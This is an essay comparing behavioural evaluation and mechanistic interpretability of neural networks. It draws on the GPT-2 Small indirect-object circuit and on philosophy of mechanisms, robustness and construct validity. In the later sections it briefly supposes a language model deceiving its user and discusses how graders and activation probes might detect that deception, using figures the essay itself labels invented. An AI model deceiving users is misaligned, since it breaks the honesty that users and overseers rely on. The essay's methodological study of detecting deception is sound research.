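# Do behavioural evaluations and mechanistic interpretability study the same thing in a neural network?

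## Two ways to study a trained network, and what "the same object" could mean

Behavioural evaluation and mechanistic interpretability are two ways of studying a trained neural network. A behavioural evaluation gives the network inputs and scores its outputs, without using anything the network computes in between. The mathematics and coding scores that companies publish with a new language model come from behavioural evaluations. Mechanistic interpretability studies how the network's internal parts and their interactions produce those outputs. Its results are more like a wiring diagram, showing which components pass what information to which others and how that affects the answer.

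Researchers often describe behavioural evaluations and mechanistic interpretability as complementary. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, compare them to behaviourism and the cognitive science that displaced it in the 1960s. Behaviourists studied people only through stimulus and response, while cognitive scientists also studied mental representations and processing. Davies and Khakzar think the two ways of studying networks should keep informing each other.

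Evidence from behavioural evaluations and mechanistic interpretability can be complementary only if it bears on something in common, and it isn't obvious what that is. Suppose testers question a language model at length and catch no deceptive answers, while another team finds a pattern inside the same model that they label "deception". If both results concern the same property, they conflict and somebody has made a mistake, but both can be right if they concern different things that share a name.

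### What a trained network is

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights, which then stay fixed unless somebody trains the network further. For each input, the network also computes a long series of intermediate numbers, called activations, which change with the input. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, suggest thinking of the weights as implementing an algorithm that turns an input into activations and then, step by step, into an output. Developers design the training process rather than the algorithm itself, and in almost all cases they do not know what algorithm the process has produced.

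In a language model the input is a text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The output is a number for every token in the vocabulary, called a logit, and a standard formula turns the logits $z$ into probabilities for the next token:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

To generate text, a program draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the end of the input and runs the network again. The same weights and prompt can therefore produce different texts.

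Most current language models are transformers, a design with two main kinds of component. An attention head moves information between positions in the text: at each position it spreads a fixed amount of "attention" over that position and the earlier ones, and brings in a weighted mixture of what it finds there. A multilayer perceptron, or MLP, transforms the information at each position separately. Both kinds add their results to a running total, the residual stream, from which later components read. Leaving out some rescaling, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the total after layer $\ell$ as

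$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the total after the attention heads of that layer have made their additions. Because the contributions add up, a researcher can take out or exchange a single one and see what happens downstream.

Engineers call a trained network a "model", which can cause confusion. Crook and Kästner point out in *Don't Fear the Bogeyman* that in philosophy of science, a model is a structure that somebody builds to represent a target. A language model can itself be the target of such a model.

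### How each method proceeds

A behavioural evaluation starts with a choice of inputs, say a few hundred questions with known answers. The tester runs the network on each input $x_i$ and collects an output $y_i$, either by sampling text or by reading off the probabilities of particular tokens. A scoring rule $s$ then gives each output a number, perhaps 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the tester averages:

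$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s(x_i, y_i)$$

Behavioural evaluation takes few resources and requires no access to the weights. The evaluator must also choose the inputs, the sampling method, the scoring rule and, for systems that use tools, the software harness around the network, none of which is a fact about the network itself.

A circuit analysis, the best-known kind of mechanistic study, also begins with a set of inputs and a number that measures performance on them. A circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections that, according to its discoverers, carries out a given task. To find one, researchers interfere with the network while it runs. In an ablation, they remove a component's activation, or overwrite it with something uninformative, and see how far performance falls. In activation patching, they run the network on one input but replace an activation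 at a chosen place with the one computed there for another input. If the answer shifts towards the right answer for the second input, that place carries information on which the answer depends. The researchers keep the components that affect the result when disturbed, form a hypothesis about what each one does, and test it. Sharkey and colleagues summarise these steps as decomposition, description and validation.

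Probes work the other way, from a concept to the components that might encode it. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property off a network's activations. In Davies and Khakzar's example, a probe receives the activations for each word of "The cat meows for dinner" and must output determiner, noun, verb, preposition, noun. If it succeeds, the information can be extracted from the activations, but the network may not use it, and a sufficiently powerful probe may memorise the answers. Sharkey and colleagues therefore treat probe results as correlations. Barez and colleagues count a probe as mechanistic once researchers use the direction it has found to intervene on the network.

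Circuit analysis includes a good deal of behavioural testing. The effect of an ablation is the difference between the network's performance scores with and without the component. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) mentions this overlap when arguing that a strict dichotomy between behavioural and mechanistic approaches is misleading. Circuit analysis adds the intervention and a claim about the network's parts.

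### One task studied by both methods

GPT-2 Small, which OpenAI released in 2019, is a tiny language model by present standards, with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. Given the words "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", it normally rates "Mary" as a more likely continuation than "John". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tried to explain how the network does this. They named the task indirect object identification, after the grammatical role of the missing word.

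They measured behaviour from the network's outputs alone, using 15 sentence templates filled with random names, places and objects. Over 100,000 sentences, the logit of the right name exceeded the logit of the wrong one by 3.56 on average. Since a difference of logits is the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities, that corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1. The right name had the higher logit in 99.3% of sentences, but its average probability was only 49%, because the network spreads the rest over other continuations.

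To find the circuit, the researchers started at the output and worked backwards. They paired each sentence with another that used the same template but three unrelated names, so that no name was the obvious completion. Then they ran the network on the original sentence while replacing what one head sent directly to the output with what the same head had computed for the paired sentence. They call this refinement of activation patching "path patching" because it alters only one route through the network. For three heads, in the tenth and eleventh layers, the replacement caused a large drop in the logit difference. On the original sentences, these heads directed most of their attention to the right name, 0.59 on average out of 1. They also copied whatever name they attended to. In over 95% of cases in a separate test, the input name was among the five tokens that the head promoted most, compared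 with less than 20% for an average head. Wang and colleagues called them Name Mover Heads. Two other heads lower the score of the name they attend to, possibly limiting the network's confidence when it is wrong.

The researchers repeated the procedure one step further back and identified four heads that steer the Name Movers away from "John". These S-Inhibition Heads (S stands for subject) pass on information about the repeated name, mostly where it first appeared in the sentence and less which name it is. That information comes from earlier heads. Duplicate Token Heads, at the second "John", attend to the first one. Induction Heads get the same information in a different way, using Previous Token Heads, which record at the word after the first "John" what came before it. Together, the heads find the names, discard any that occurs twice, and output the one that is left.

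The seventh class, the Backup Name Mover Heads, was unexpected. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three Name Mover Heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads took over the copying. The researchers added eight of these backup heads to the circuit. In these ablations, they replaced each head's activation with its average over the sentences with unrelated names, because setting it to zero had given noisy results.

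The complete circuit has 26 of the network's 144 attention heads. When every other head was averaged out in this way, the circuit retained 87% of the full network's logit difference, a measure called faithfulness. Wang and colleagues also tested whether the circuit and the full network would still behave alike with the same heads removed from both. The two behaved alike when the heads were chosen at random or by class. But a search for sets of heads that would make them diverge found some that put their logit differences as much as 3.09 apart, which is nearly the full network's original logit difference. The circuit therefore leaves out something that the network can use. The analysis also does not cover the MLPs, although the network cannot do the task when all of those after the first layer are removed.

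The account did yield a prediction. If the network relies on detecting the repeated name, repeating the other name too should make it choose the wrong one more often. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before John's gift, and the network rated the wrong name as more likely in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence mentioned John instead, the error rate was 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone did not cause the errors. The researchers concede that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit, given enough effort.

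This is an early result on a small network. Researchers have since automated much of the search, and many now trace units finer than attention heads, often inside a replacement model, which is a substitute network that is easier to interpret. The case remains useful because its behavioural and mechanistic accounts are both so complete.

### Data and phenomena

Bogen and Woodward (1988), in *Saving the Phenomena*, argue that scientific theories rarely explain the results scientists record. Theories explain phenomena, which are stable, repeatable features of the world. The recorded results are data, which serve as evidence that a phenomenon exists. This distinction is a reason to be careful about saying that the behavioural half discovered GPT-2 Small's 99.3% score and that the circuit then explained it.

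Their simplest example is the melting point of lead. Repeated measurements give slightly different values, and the accepted figure of about 327 °C is an estimate from those values that need not match any single reading. A theory of molecular structure can explain why lead melts near that temperature, but not why the thermometer showed a particular value on a particular afternoon, because that also depended on the purity of the sample, the position of the sensor, the observer's attention and other factors. Data are specific to the set-up that produced them, but a phenomenon should show up under several procedures. If it appears under only one, or changes its character with the details of the procedure, scientists rightly suspect an artefact of the method. The distinction between data and phenomena has critics, some of whom doubt that science needs it. Woodward (2011) restated and defended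 it in *Data and phenomena*.

Two of Bogen and Woodward's other cases bear on how two methods can relate. In 1973 physicists at two laboratories detected weak neutral currents, a kind of particle interaction. One group had about 290,000 photographs of particle tracks, of which roughly 100 counted as evidence. The other had about 330 records from electronic detectors, of which 8 counted. The two groups detected the same phenomenon from data that had almost nothing in common. In the other case, the psychologists Brenda Milner and Hans-Lukas Teuber had similar kinds of data but took them as evidence of different phenomena. Both studied people with damage to the frontal lobes of the brain, combining a record of the damage with scores on psychological tests. Milner concluded that such damage makes it harder to abandon a failing strategy, while Teuber concluded that it disturbs the coordination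 of movement and sensation.

Scores and patching effects are both data in this sense. The 99.3% depends on the 15 templates and on a scoring rule that compares only two names. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), a later audit of the same network on the same task, reports an accuracy of 79.7%. Different prompts or a stricter rule could produce such a gap without any change in the network. Requiring "Mary" to outrank every other token in the vocabulary, for example, is stricter than requiring it to outrank "John". The patching effects depend just as much on seemingly arbitrary choices, such as which twin sentences to use and the use of averages rather than zeros.

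The scores are evidence of a regularity in the outputs, namely that GPT-2 Small rates the unrepeated name above the repeated one in sentences of this type. The patching effects also bear on that regularity, since each is a change in the same logit difference. But some of the internal results support other kinds of regularity. One is that three heads, the Name Mover Heads, copy names, which Wang and colleagues confirmed by several methods, as Bogen and Woodward would want. Another is that backup heads take over when the network is damaged, which no test of the intact network's outputs would have recorded.

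### Three senses of "the same object"

"The same object" could therefore mean at least three things. Both methods may study the same artefact, meaning one set of weights. They may study the same phenomenon, meaning that their data are evidence for one regularity. Or they may study the same property, meaning one construct. A construct is a characteristic, such as reasoning ability or deceptiveness, that researchers cannot observe directly and infer from several measurements.

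It is easiest to establish that both methods study the same artefact, since anyone with access can compare the files. The standard definitions also guarantee this. Barez and colleagues define both behavioural and mechanistic study as the study of a function $f_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for the weights. Behavioural study uses only pairs of inputs and outputs from a finite test set, while mechanistic study also uses the activations and weights. In this sense, both clearly study the same object when applied to GPT-2 Small, although an ablated network no longer computes quite the same function as the original.

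Two studies of the same artefact can investigate different phenomena. Suppose a tester takes the same weights and the same sentences but samples one next word each time and counts how often it is "Mary". With an average probability of 49%, the count would come to about half. The tester might well want to know why the network so often continues with something else, and the circuit does not explain that. Wang and colleagues designed their analysis to isolate the choice between Mary and John. They measured the network's preference between the two names, and their ablations preserve whatever is constant across sentences of one template, including the information that a name is due. The sampling test also depends on whether any name comes next, so it measures a different regularity.

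The same phenomenon can also occur in different artefacts. A regularity like the one about repeated names can hold in many networks, just as any piece of lead will melt. Wang and colleagues did a preliminary analysis of a larger model in the same family, GPT-2 Medium, and again found a small set of heads that directly influenced the output, though not all of these attended to the two names. Someone who tested behaviour in one of these networks and traced a circuit in the other might be studying one phenomenon in two artefacts, possibly with different mechanisms.

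It is harder to establish that two methods measure the same property. Suppose a test designer presents the sentences about Mary and John as a measure of whether a language model grasps grammatical roles. In all 15 templates the indirect object is also the name that occurs once, so a network that understood who receives the drink would earn the same score as one that only ruled out repeated names. The circuit seems to do the latter. The experiment with the extra mention of Mary fits neither explanation fully. A network that had grasped the roles should not have done worse when "Mary had a good day" was added. But a network that only ruled out repeated names should not have favoured the right name when both names occurred twice, and the right name still came out ahead in about 77% of those sentences. The behavioural scores and the circuit can therefore concern the same artefact and the same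 regularity without either being shown to measure grammatical understanding. Researchers have to show separately that a test measures what it is meant to measure, which psychologists call construct validity. A property can also belong to more than one network. If reasoning ability is a single property, an exam for one model and a probe on another could both measure it with no artefact in common.

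There are four views of how the methods relate, each with different answers to these questions. The first is that a behavioural test identifies a regularity and a circuit explains it, so both methods study a single phenomenon. The second treats a test score and an internal reading as two measurements of one hidden property, much like readings of one temperature from two different instruments. The third, more sceptical view is that each method's procedures define what it studies, so two methods can use the same name without studying the same thing. The fourth is that both methods build idealised models, simplified and deliberately distorted, of one network, which remains their common target even where the models disagree.

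## The view that behaviour is what circuits explain

When something touches a roundworm's head, the worm backs away. *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited* (Craver, Glennan and Povich, 2021) describes how neuroscientists can explain this from start to finish. Sensory neurons turn the touch into an electrical signal, and other neurons relay it to the muscles that drive the worm backwards. An experimenter who taps worms and counts how many retreat is studying the same phenomenon as a colleague who traces the neurons to explain how the retreat happens.

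The first view of the two methods treats neural networks in the same way. Behavioural tests show that GPT-2 Small prefers the name that occurs once, and the circuit explains how the network produces this preference.

### What makes something a mechanism

This view draws on the "new mechanists", philosophers of science who analyse explanations that work by taking a system apart. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (Rabiza, 2024) collects several of their differently worded definitions of a mechanism. Stuart Glennan (1996) defines a mechanism as a complex system that produces a behaviour through the interaction of its parts. Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver (2000) describe entities whose activities lead from set-up conditions to termination conditions. William Bechtel and Adele Abrahamsen (2005) say the scientist's job is to find the parts, work out what each one does,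 and determine how their organisation produces the phenomenon.

All of these definitions tie a mechanism to something it does. Craver and colleagues say there are mechanisms only for particular things the worm does, such as backing away from a touch, and no mechanism of the worm or its nervous system. A stopped clock has working parts only in the sense that someone can imagine it running and ask which pieces would contribute.

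By this reasoning, GPT-2 Small has no single mechanism for researchers to discover. The 26 attention heads in the circuit form a mechanism for choosing between two names, but they might be an arbitrary selection relative to some other task. No one can check a claim about a circuit until the researcher says what the circuit is for. This is the best argument that the two methods study the same thing, because it makes the behaviour part of what identifies the circuit.

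### Testing whether a part belongs

A network contains far more than any one mechanism uses, so researchers need a way to tell which parts belong. Craver proposed one in 2007, called mutual manipulability. Suppose a system S does something, written ψ, and a component X does something, written φ. Three conditions are together enough to show that X's activity belongs to the mechanism for ψ:

- X is a part of S.
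- Some change to X's φ-ing changes S's ψ-ing.
- Some change to S's ψ-ing changes X's φ-ing.

Craver took the conditions from three kinds of experiment that are common in neuroscience. Each has a counterpart in interpretability.

| Experiment | On the worm | On a network |
|---|---|---|
| Inhibit a part and observe the whole | Remove a touch neuron, then tap the head | Ablate an attention head, then run the task |
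| Stimulate a part and observe the whole | Send current into the neuron | Patch in an activation from another input |
| Engage the whole and observe the part | Tap the head and record from the neuron | Run the task and record the head's activations |

Wang and colleagues gathered evidence for GPT-2 Small's Name Mover Heads in both directions, by intervening on the heads and by recording where the heads attended. A probe alone supplies only the last row of the table. Blood flow in the brain increases while people perform cognitive tasks, but Craver excluded it from the mechanism because preventing the increase would not stop anyone performing the task. Information that a probe can read from a network's activations might likewise play no part in producing the network's behaviour.

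Critics objected that the third condition makes no sense. Craver had borrowed his idea of an experiment from James Woodward's theory of causation. To show that one thing affects another, an experimenter must change the first without affecting the second by any other route. But the neuron's firing is part of the worm's retreat, so nobody can change the retreat first and let the neuron follow.

Craver and colleagues answered by replacing the whole with its two ends. The process begins with an input condition ψ<sub>in</sub>, the tap, and finishes with an output condition ψ<sub>out</sub>, the backward movement. A part belongs to the mechanism if its activity lies causally between them:

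$$\psi_{\text{in}} \rightarrow \cdots \rightarrow \varphi \rightarrow \cdots \rightarrow \psi_{\text{out}}$$

The three experiments now test ordinary causal claims. Preventing φ should disrupt the output, stimulating φ should produce it, and φ should occur whenever the input leads to the output in the normal way.

The repaired test suits neural networks well. The prompt is ψ<sub>in</sub>, the logits are ψ<sub>out</sub>, and φ is something the network computes in between. A behavioural evaluation records the prompt and the logits, and a circuit analysis describes the computation that connects them. The two methods study the same phenomenon if they use the same kind of input and read the output in the same way.

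Craver and colleagues add a matching condition, which requires the activity an experimenter produces by intervening to be of the same kind, and in the same range, as the activity that occurs when the system runs normally. For example, brushing a worm's head makes a touch neuron fire faster. Extreme stimulation can kill that neuron but brushing can't, because the two produce different ranges of firing. Similarly, a researcher who adds an enormous vector to a network's activations may change its answers without learning how it normally arrives at them. Setting an activation to zero carries the same risk if the component never outputs zero in ordinary use, which is one reason to set it to its average value instead.

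Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, object that the repaired test can show that a part belongs to a mechanism but never that it doesn't. Either kidney can regulate the blood's concentration on its own, so removing one has no effect, although both belong to the mechanism. GPT-2 Small's backup heads create the same difficulty, since a head may seem irrelevant only because others can take over its function. Circuit researchers therefore have stronger grounds for including heads than for excluding them.

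Baumgartner and Casini also object that if the phenomenon is the relation between input and output, tapping the worm changes only the input. Changing the relation would require rewiring the worm or, for a network, retraining it or editing its weights. They conclude that the repaired account gives up the special relation between parts and wholes that Craver set out to describe, leaving only ordinary causal explanation. Philosophers are still looking for ways to keep the part-whole relation. Kistler (2025), for instance, builds a separate causal model for each candidate part and then merges them into one model with several levels. This dispute matters little to whether behavioural evaluations and mechanistic interpretability study the same thing, because even if a circuit is just a causal chain, it still runs between the prompt and the output that the behavioural tester records.

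### Marr's levels and levels of mechanism

It is tempting to say that behavioural evaluations study a network at a high level and circuit analyses study it at a low one. But "level" has two meanings here. One comes from David Marr's work of 1982 on information-processing systems, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, apply to neural networks. Marr distinguished three levels of analysis:

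- The computational level covers what the system computes and why that is appropriate to its goal.
- The algorithmic level covers how the system represents its inputs and outputs, and the steps that lead from one to the other.
- The implementation level covers how a physical device carries out those steps.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi put a network's matrix multiplications, and the hardware that performs them, at the implementation level. Researchers already know essentially everything about that level but lack an account of the other two, the computational and the algorithmic. A computational account of GPT-2 Small might be that it supplies the name of the person who receives the drink. At the algorithmic level, it finds the names, discards the repeated one and outputs the other.

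Marr's levels are different descriptions of one process, whereas levels of mechanism relate parts to wholes. The circuit contains attention heads, and each head contains operations that determine where it attends and what it copies from there. The algorithm is not part of the task in the way a head is part of the circuit. One can also ask all three of Marr's questions about a single head. Marr's levels always number three, but the number of levels of mechanism depends on how deeply a system's working parts are nested.

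Confusing the two makes the work of behavioural evaluations and interpretability look more separate than it is. The circuit is evidence about the computational level as well as the algorithmic one, and test scores alone may not show what a network computes, as with the sentences about Mary and John.

Matching outputs also cannot establish that an explanation is right. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network. The GPT-2 Small circuit's 87% score is a measure of this kind. They call an explanation explanatorily faithful, over a given range of inputs, to the extent that the intermediate values it predicts at each layer also match the network's. A circuit could do well on the first measure and badly on the second, in which case it would reproduce the behaviour the tester found without explaining it.

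### Studying networks as biologists study organisms

Kästner and Crook (2024) argue in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* that once AI systems become complex enough, researchers should investigate them as life scientists investigate organisms. Researchers would break a behaviour down into simpler functions (decomposition), assign those functions to parts of the system (localisation), and build the system back up to see whether the account works (recomposition).

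Their main example is a study of InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. Chris Olah and colleagues generated pictures that strongly activated particular neurons, and sorted the neurons of the first five layers into families by what they responded to. Some seemed to detect curves. By tracing the connections back towards the input, the researchers found that early neurons detect simple edges, and later ones combine the edges into lines and then the lines into curves. To check that the neurons weren't responding only to certain curved objects, they used artificial images and found that neither fill nor colour mattered. One of them then set the weights of a curve-detecting network by hand, following the algorithm they had inferred, and this network responded much as the original did. The circuit has about 50,000 parameters, but what it does can be described in a few sentences.

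This is impressive evidence about a mechanism, but the mechanism explains how certain neurons respond to curves. A behavioural evaluation of InceptionV1 would score the labels the network gives to pictures. The two studies concern the same phenomenon only if someone also shows how detecting curves contributes to those labels.

Williams and colleagues offer a way to make this connection. They point out that mechanisms can sit inside other mechanisms, so a part's activity can itself be a phenomenon with its own mechanism. They adopt Bechtel's advice to look "down, around and up", meaning at the parts, how they work together, and the larger behaviour they contribute to. On their account, an internal structure explains something only once researchers have confirmed its role by observing effects on the system's outputs. The curve-detector study, as Kästner and Crook describe it, examines the parts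 and how they work together much more than the larger behaviour.

Williams and colleagues also argue that behaviour can narrow down the algorithms a network might be using, which is part of why they object to setting "mechanistic" methods against "behavioural" ones. Different algorithms tend to fail in different cases, so a tester who studies unusual cases and patterns of error may be able to tell them apart before anyone examines the network's internals.

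CLIP, a network trained to match images with text, illustrates how the two kinds of evidence can work together. When researchers stuck a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Inside CLIP, researchers found neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which explains the mistake and makes similar ones predictable. Kästner and Crook use the case to show the limits of testing, arguing that ordinary reliability testing would not have led anyone to expect the mistake. But the mistake is itself a behaviour, and a test with labelled apples detects it easily. The internal study adds a reason to run that test and an explanation of the result.

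Much behavioural evaluation does not fit this view. Williams and colleagues warn against equating the study of behaviour with scoring success at a task, but many evaluations do this. A circuit researcher can learn very little about what to explain from a coding score averaged over hundreds of unrelated problems. Feest argues that experimenters in the cognitive and behavioural sciences aim mainly to describe and explore, and that the literature on mechanisms has given a skewed picture of their work by concentrating on explanation. If the same is true of people who test language models, their tests can supply phenomena for circuits to explain, but this is seldom the tests' purpose.

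Neural networks may also not have mechanisms in the required sense. Rabiza considers the objection that a network is a mathematical specification, while a full mechanistic explanation includes physical detail. He replies that an account of a network can be a "mechanism sketch", which deliberately omits the hardware because the same computation can run on many kinds of machine. A harder problem is that a network's functions may be spread so widely that the network doesn't divide into parts with distinct roles. Kästner and Crook think this is a matter of degree, and that only trying to decompose a network can settle it. The view could therefore hold for only some of a network's behaviours.

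Even a successful decomposition may not be unique. Rabiza describes work at the AI company Anthropic in which researchers split the activity of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 "features", patterns of activation that each seemed to stand for one concept. Using more features gave a finer picture. Williams and colleagues accept that decompositions can vary and deny that a network has one true decomposition. They think researchers should choose the one that best serves their purpose, such as controlling outputs or detecting deception. On this account, two circuit analyses may identify different parts and still explain the same phenomenon, because the behaviour is what they have in common.

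### When the explanation changes what it explains

Researchers' description of the behaviour can also change. Bechtel and Robert Richardson argue that scientists often "reconstitute" a phenomenon while explaining it, because the explanation changes their idea of what needed explaining. A standard example is the patient H.M., who could no longer form memories of events after surgeons removed his hippocampus, but could still learn new skills. Many researchers concluded that what they had called memory was at least two phenomena with different mechanisms.

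In a similar but smaller case, Wang and colleagues set out to explain how GPT-2 Small identifies indirect objects, and the circuit they found selects the name that is not repeated. If their explanation concerns unrepeated names, it may never have been about the phenomenon the test was supposed to measure.

Mechanists can reply that researchers rarely describe a phenomenon correctly at first, and that they come to identify it by revising the description. On this account, the first description was a provisional label for a regularity whose boundaries nobody yet knew. Although the label was wrong, the original test and the finished circuit concerned the same regularity.

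Colaço (2020), in *Recharacterizing Scientific Phenomena*, thinks mechanists overstate the role of explanations in changing how phenomena are described. He uses research on potentiation, the strengthening of signals between nerve cells, to distinguish two reactions to a surprising mechanism. Researchers may suspend judgement about their description of the phenomenon and investigate further, or they may replace it. Colaço argues that an attempt at explanation can justify suspending judgement, but that it can justify a new description only if researchers can infer from it what the phenomenon itself is like.

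The work on GPT-2 Small fits this pattern fairly well. The circuit gave Wang and colleagues a reason to doubt that the network was tracking grammatical roles. But the strongest support for a new description came from the network's behaviour, specifically the errors it made when the right name was mentioned an extra time. Colaço's exception applies here too, because the researchers had predicted those errors from the circuit. The circuit leaves out so much, though, that they could not have relied on that prediction without testing it.

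The mechanists' reply works in this case because the sentences about Mary and John are still examples of the regularity as redescribed, and the 99.3% score is still evidence for it. The new description also applies to sentences outside the original test, and a behavioural experiment could have shown it to be wrong. When these conditions hold, it is reasonable to say that the test and the circuit concerned the same phenomenon, described in two ways.

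The reply is weaker if the original phenomenon turns out to be several. Suppose a network takes a test of 100 arithmetic questions, recalling the answers to 60 and working out the other 40. A circuit for working out answers explains performance on the 40 but not the overall score, and a better description of "arithmetic ability" won't change that. The tester first has to divide the questions into these two groups, so that the test results for each group and the circuit behind them can concern the same phenomenon.

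The reply also fails if researchers redefine the phenomenon to fit the circuit. Suppose they drop every sentence type on which the circuit's output differs from the full network's, then claim that the phenomenon had only ever included the remaining types. The circuit would then match the behaviour by construction, so the match would not be evidence that the earlier test was about the same thing.

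A milder version of this worry applies to honest work too. *Reconstituting phenomena* describes phenomena as "moving targets" that researchers adapt to whichever perspective they prefer for practical reasons. Researchers may shift the description down towards the parts or up towards something more abstract. If they revise it only because the new version is more convenient to study, they claim too much when they say they have correctly identified the phenomenon.

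## The view that both methods measure the same hidden property

Researchers sometimes look inside a network to measure a property rather than to explain what the network does. Someone who trains a probe for deception usually wants to know whether the network is deceiving its user, and a tester who grades the network's answers for honesty wants to know the same thing. On this view, the probe and the test are two ways of measuring one property, and researchers don't have to explain one result in terms of the other.

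The best reason to believe that both methods measure the same property is that they make mistakes for different reasons. A grader may miss a lie because it is well written. A probe doesn't judge style, but it may respond to a topic that happened to appear in most of the lies used to train it. Suppose each method flags 40 of the same 500 conversations. If their selections were unrelated, they would have about three in common (40 × 40 / 500 = 3.2). If they have 35 in common, chance is a poor explanation, and the obvious alternative is that both detect deception.

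### The argument from coincidence

Philosophers of science worked out this kind of reasoning for laboratory instruments. Hacking's 1983 book chapter *Microscopes*, which takes up his 1981 paper "Do We See Through a Microscope?", describes small dots, called dense bodies, that electron microscopes show in blood platelets. The dots might have been real parts of the cell or artefacts of the microscope. Richard Skaer, Hacking's mentor in the laboratory, expected to prove that they were artefacts. He mounted slices of platelet on tiny metal grids with a letter in each square, photographed them with an electron microscope, and then looked at the same squares with a fluorescence microscope. The dots appeared again in the same arrangement, which convinced Skaer that they were not artefacts.

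Electron transmission and fluorescence have almost no physics in common. Hacking argues that it would be a preposterous coincidence for both processes to keep producing the same arrangement of dots if the dots were not in the cell.

Both microscopes also showed dots in the same places, which is much harder to explain away than two similar counts. For a network, the equivalent would be agreement on individual conversations. If a grader and a probe each flag 8% of conversations as deceptive, they may be flagging entirely different ones. Skaer's pictures showed that dense bodies exist, but not what they are. Hacking says biologists need biochemistry for that. Similarly, a grader and a probe that agree on 35 conversations have probably found something, but it could be evasiveness, role-play, or a sensitive topic.

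Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, treats such cases as examples of a general strategy, in which scientists use several means of determination to "triangulate" on a common phenomenon, object or result. Philosophers call a result robust when these different means agree on it. One of Wimsatt's epigraphs, from the biologist Richard Levins, is "Our truth is the intersection of independent lies". Independence matters a great deal, as a small calculation with invented figures shows.

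Suppose that 10% of conversations are deceptive, and that each instrument flags 80% of the deceptive ones and 5% of the honest ones. If one instrument flags a conversation, the probability that it is deceptive rises from 10% to 64%. If both flag it, and their errors are independent, the odds become

$$\frac{0.1}{0.9}\times\frac{0.8\times 0.8}{0.05\times 0.05}\approx 28$$

or a probability of about 97%. Now suppose that whenever one instrument flags an honest conversation by mistake, the other repeats the mistake 80% of the time. The lower part of the fraction becomes 0.05 × 0.8, and the probability falls back to 64%. The second instrument has added nothing, although the two agree more often than before.

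### Validating a test of something nobody can see

Constructs such as deceptiveness have no location, so researchers can't compare two measurements of them dot by dot, as a biologist can with two pictures of a dense body. Psychologists face the same problem when they check questionnaires about anxiety. In 1955 Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed that a construct gets its meaning from a "nomological network", a web of expected relations to other constructs and to observable things. Reasoning ability, for example, should correlate with working memory but only weakly with emotional intelligence. A reasoning test has construct validity to the extent that its scores follow this pattern.

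An internal reading can be one more measurement in such a web. If a probe detects deception, its readings should agree with the judgements of careful graders, rise when the network has an incentive to give a false answer, and stay the same when someone translates the conversation into French.

In 1959, Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske turned part of this idea into a procedure called the multitrait-multimethod matrix. Researchers measure several properties, each by several methods, and correlate every measurement with every other. Measurements of the same property should agree even when the methods differ (convergent validity). They should also agree more closely than measurements of different properties, even when those are made by the same method (discriminant validity).

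Suppose researchers measure deception and confidence in 500 conversations with one network. For each property, graders score every conversation from its text, and a probe scores it from the network's activations. This gives four sets of scores, with six pairwise correlations. All the figures in this example are invented.

| Pair of measurements | What the pair shares | Pattern A | Pattern B |
|---|---|---|---|
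| Deception by graders, deception by probe | Property | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Confidence by graders, confidence by probe | Property | 0.65 | 0.15 |
| Deception by graders, confidence by graders | Method | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Deception by probe, confidence by probe | Method | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| Deception by graders, confidence by probe | Neither | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Confidence by graders, deception by probe | Neither | 0.15 | 0.10 |

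Pattern A supports the view that graders and probes measure the same properties. Grader and probe measurements agree well for both deception and confidence, while scores for deception differ from those for confidence even when the same graders assign both.

In pattern B, the scores depend mainly on the method. The graders' marks for deception rise with their marks for confidence, perhaps because they distrust anything the network states firmly. The two probes' readings also rise together, perhaps because both respond to the length of the conversation. A grader's mark for deception barely helps to predict the deception probe's reading, so the two measurements of "deception" have little in common.

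A high correlation between the graders' and the probe's deception scores doesn't by itself show that both measure deception. If all six correlations in the matrix were near 0.70, some broader difference between conversations could be producing all of them, and the matrix would be no evidence that either method had measured deception in particular.

### What this approach finds in language models

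Makers of benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models, have mostly not done this kind of work. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for language models. Of these papers, 53.4% offered any evidence of construct validity, and 35.2% compared the new benchmark with others for similar phenomena. Most defined what they were measuring, but the reviewers judged nearly half of those definitions contested.

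In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (March 2026), Freiesleben proposes that researchers draw up the web of relations before writing any questions. They would then build a test for each narrow task within an ability, combine the results into a score for that ability, and check whether ability scores correlate across many models as the web predicts. For reasoning, he suggests starting from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a well-supported account of how human mental abilities relate. He accepts that reasoning may relate differently to a language model's other abilities.

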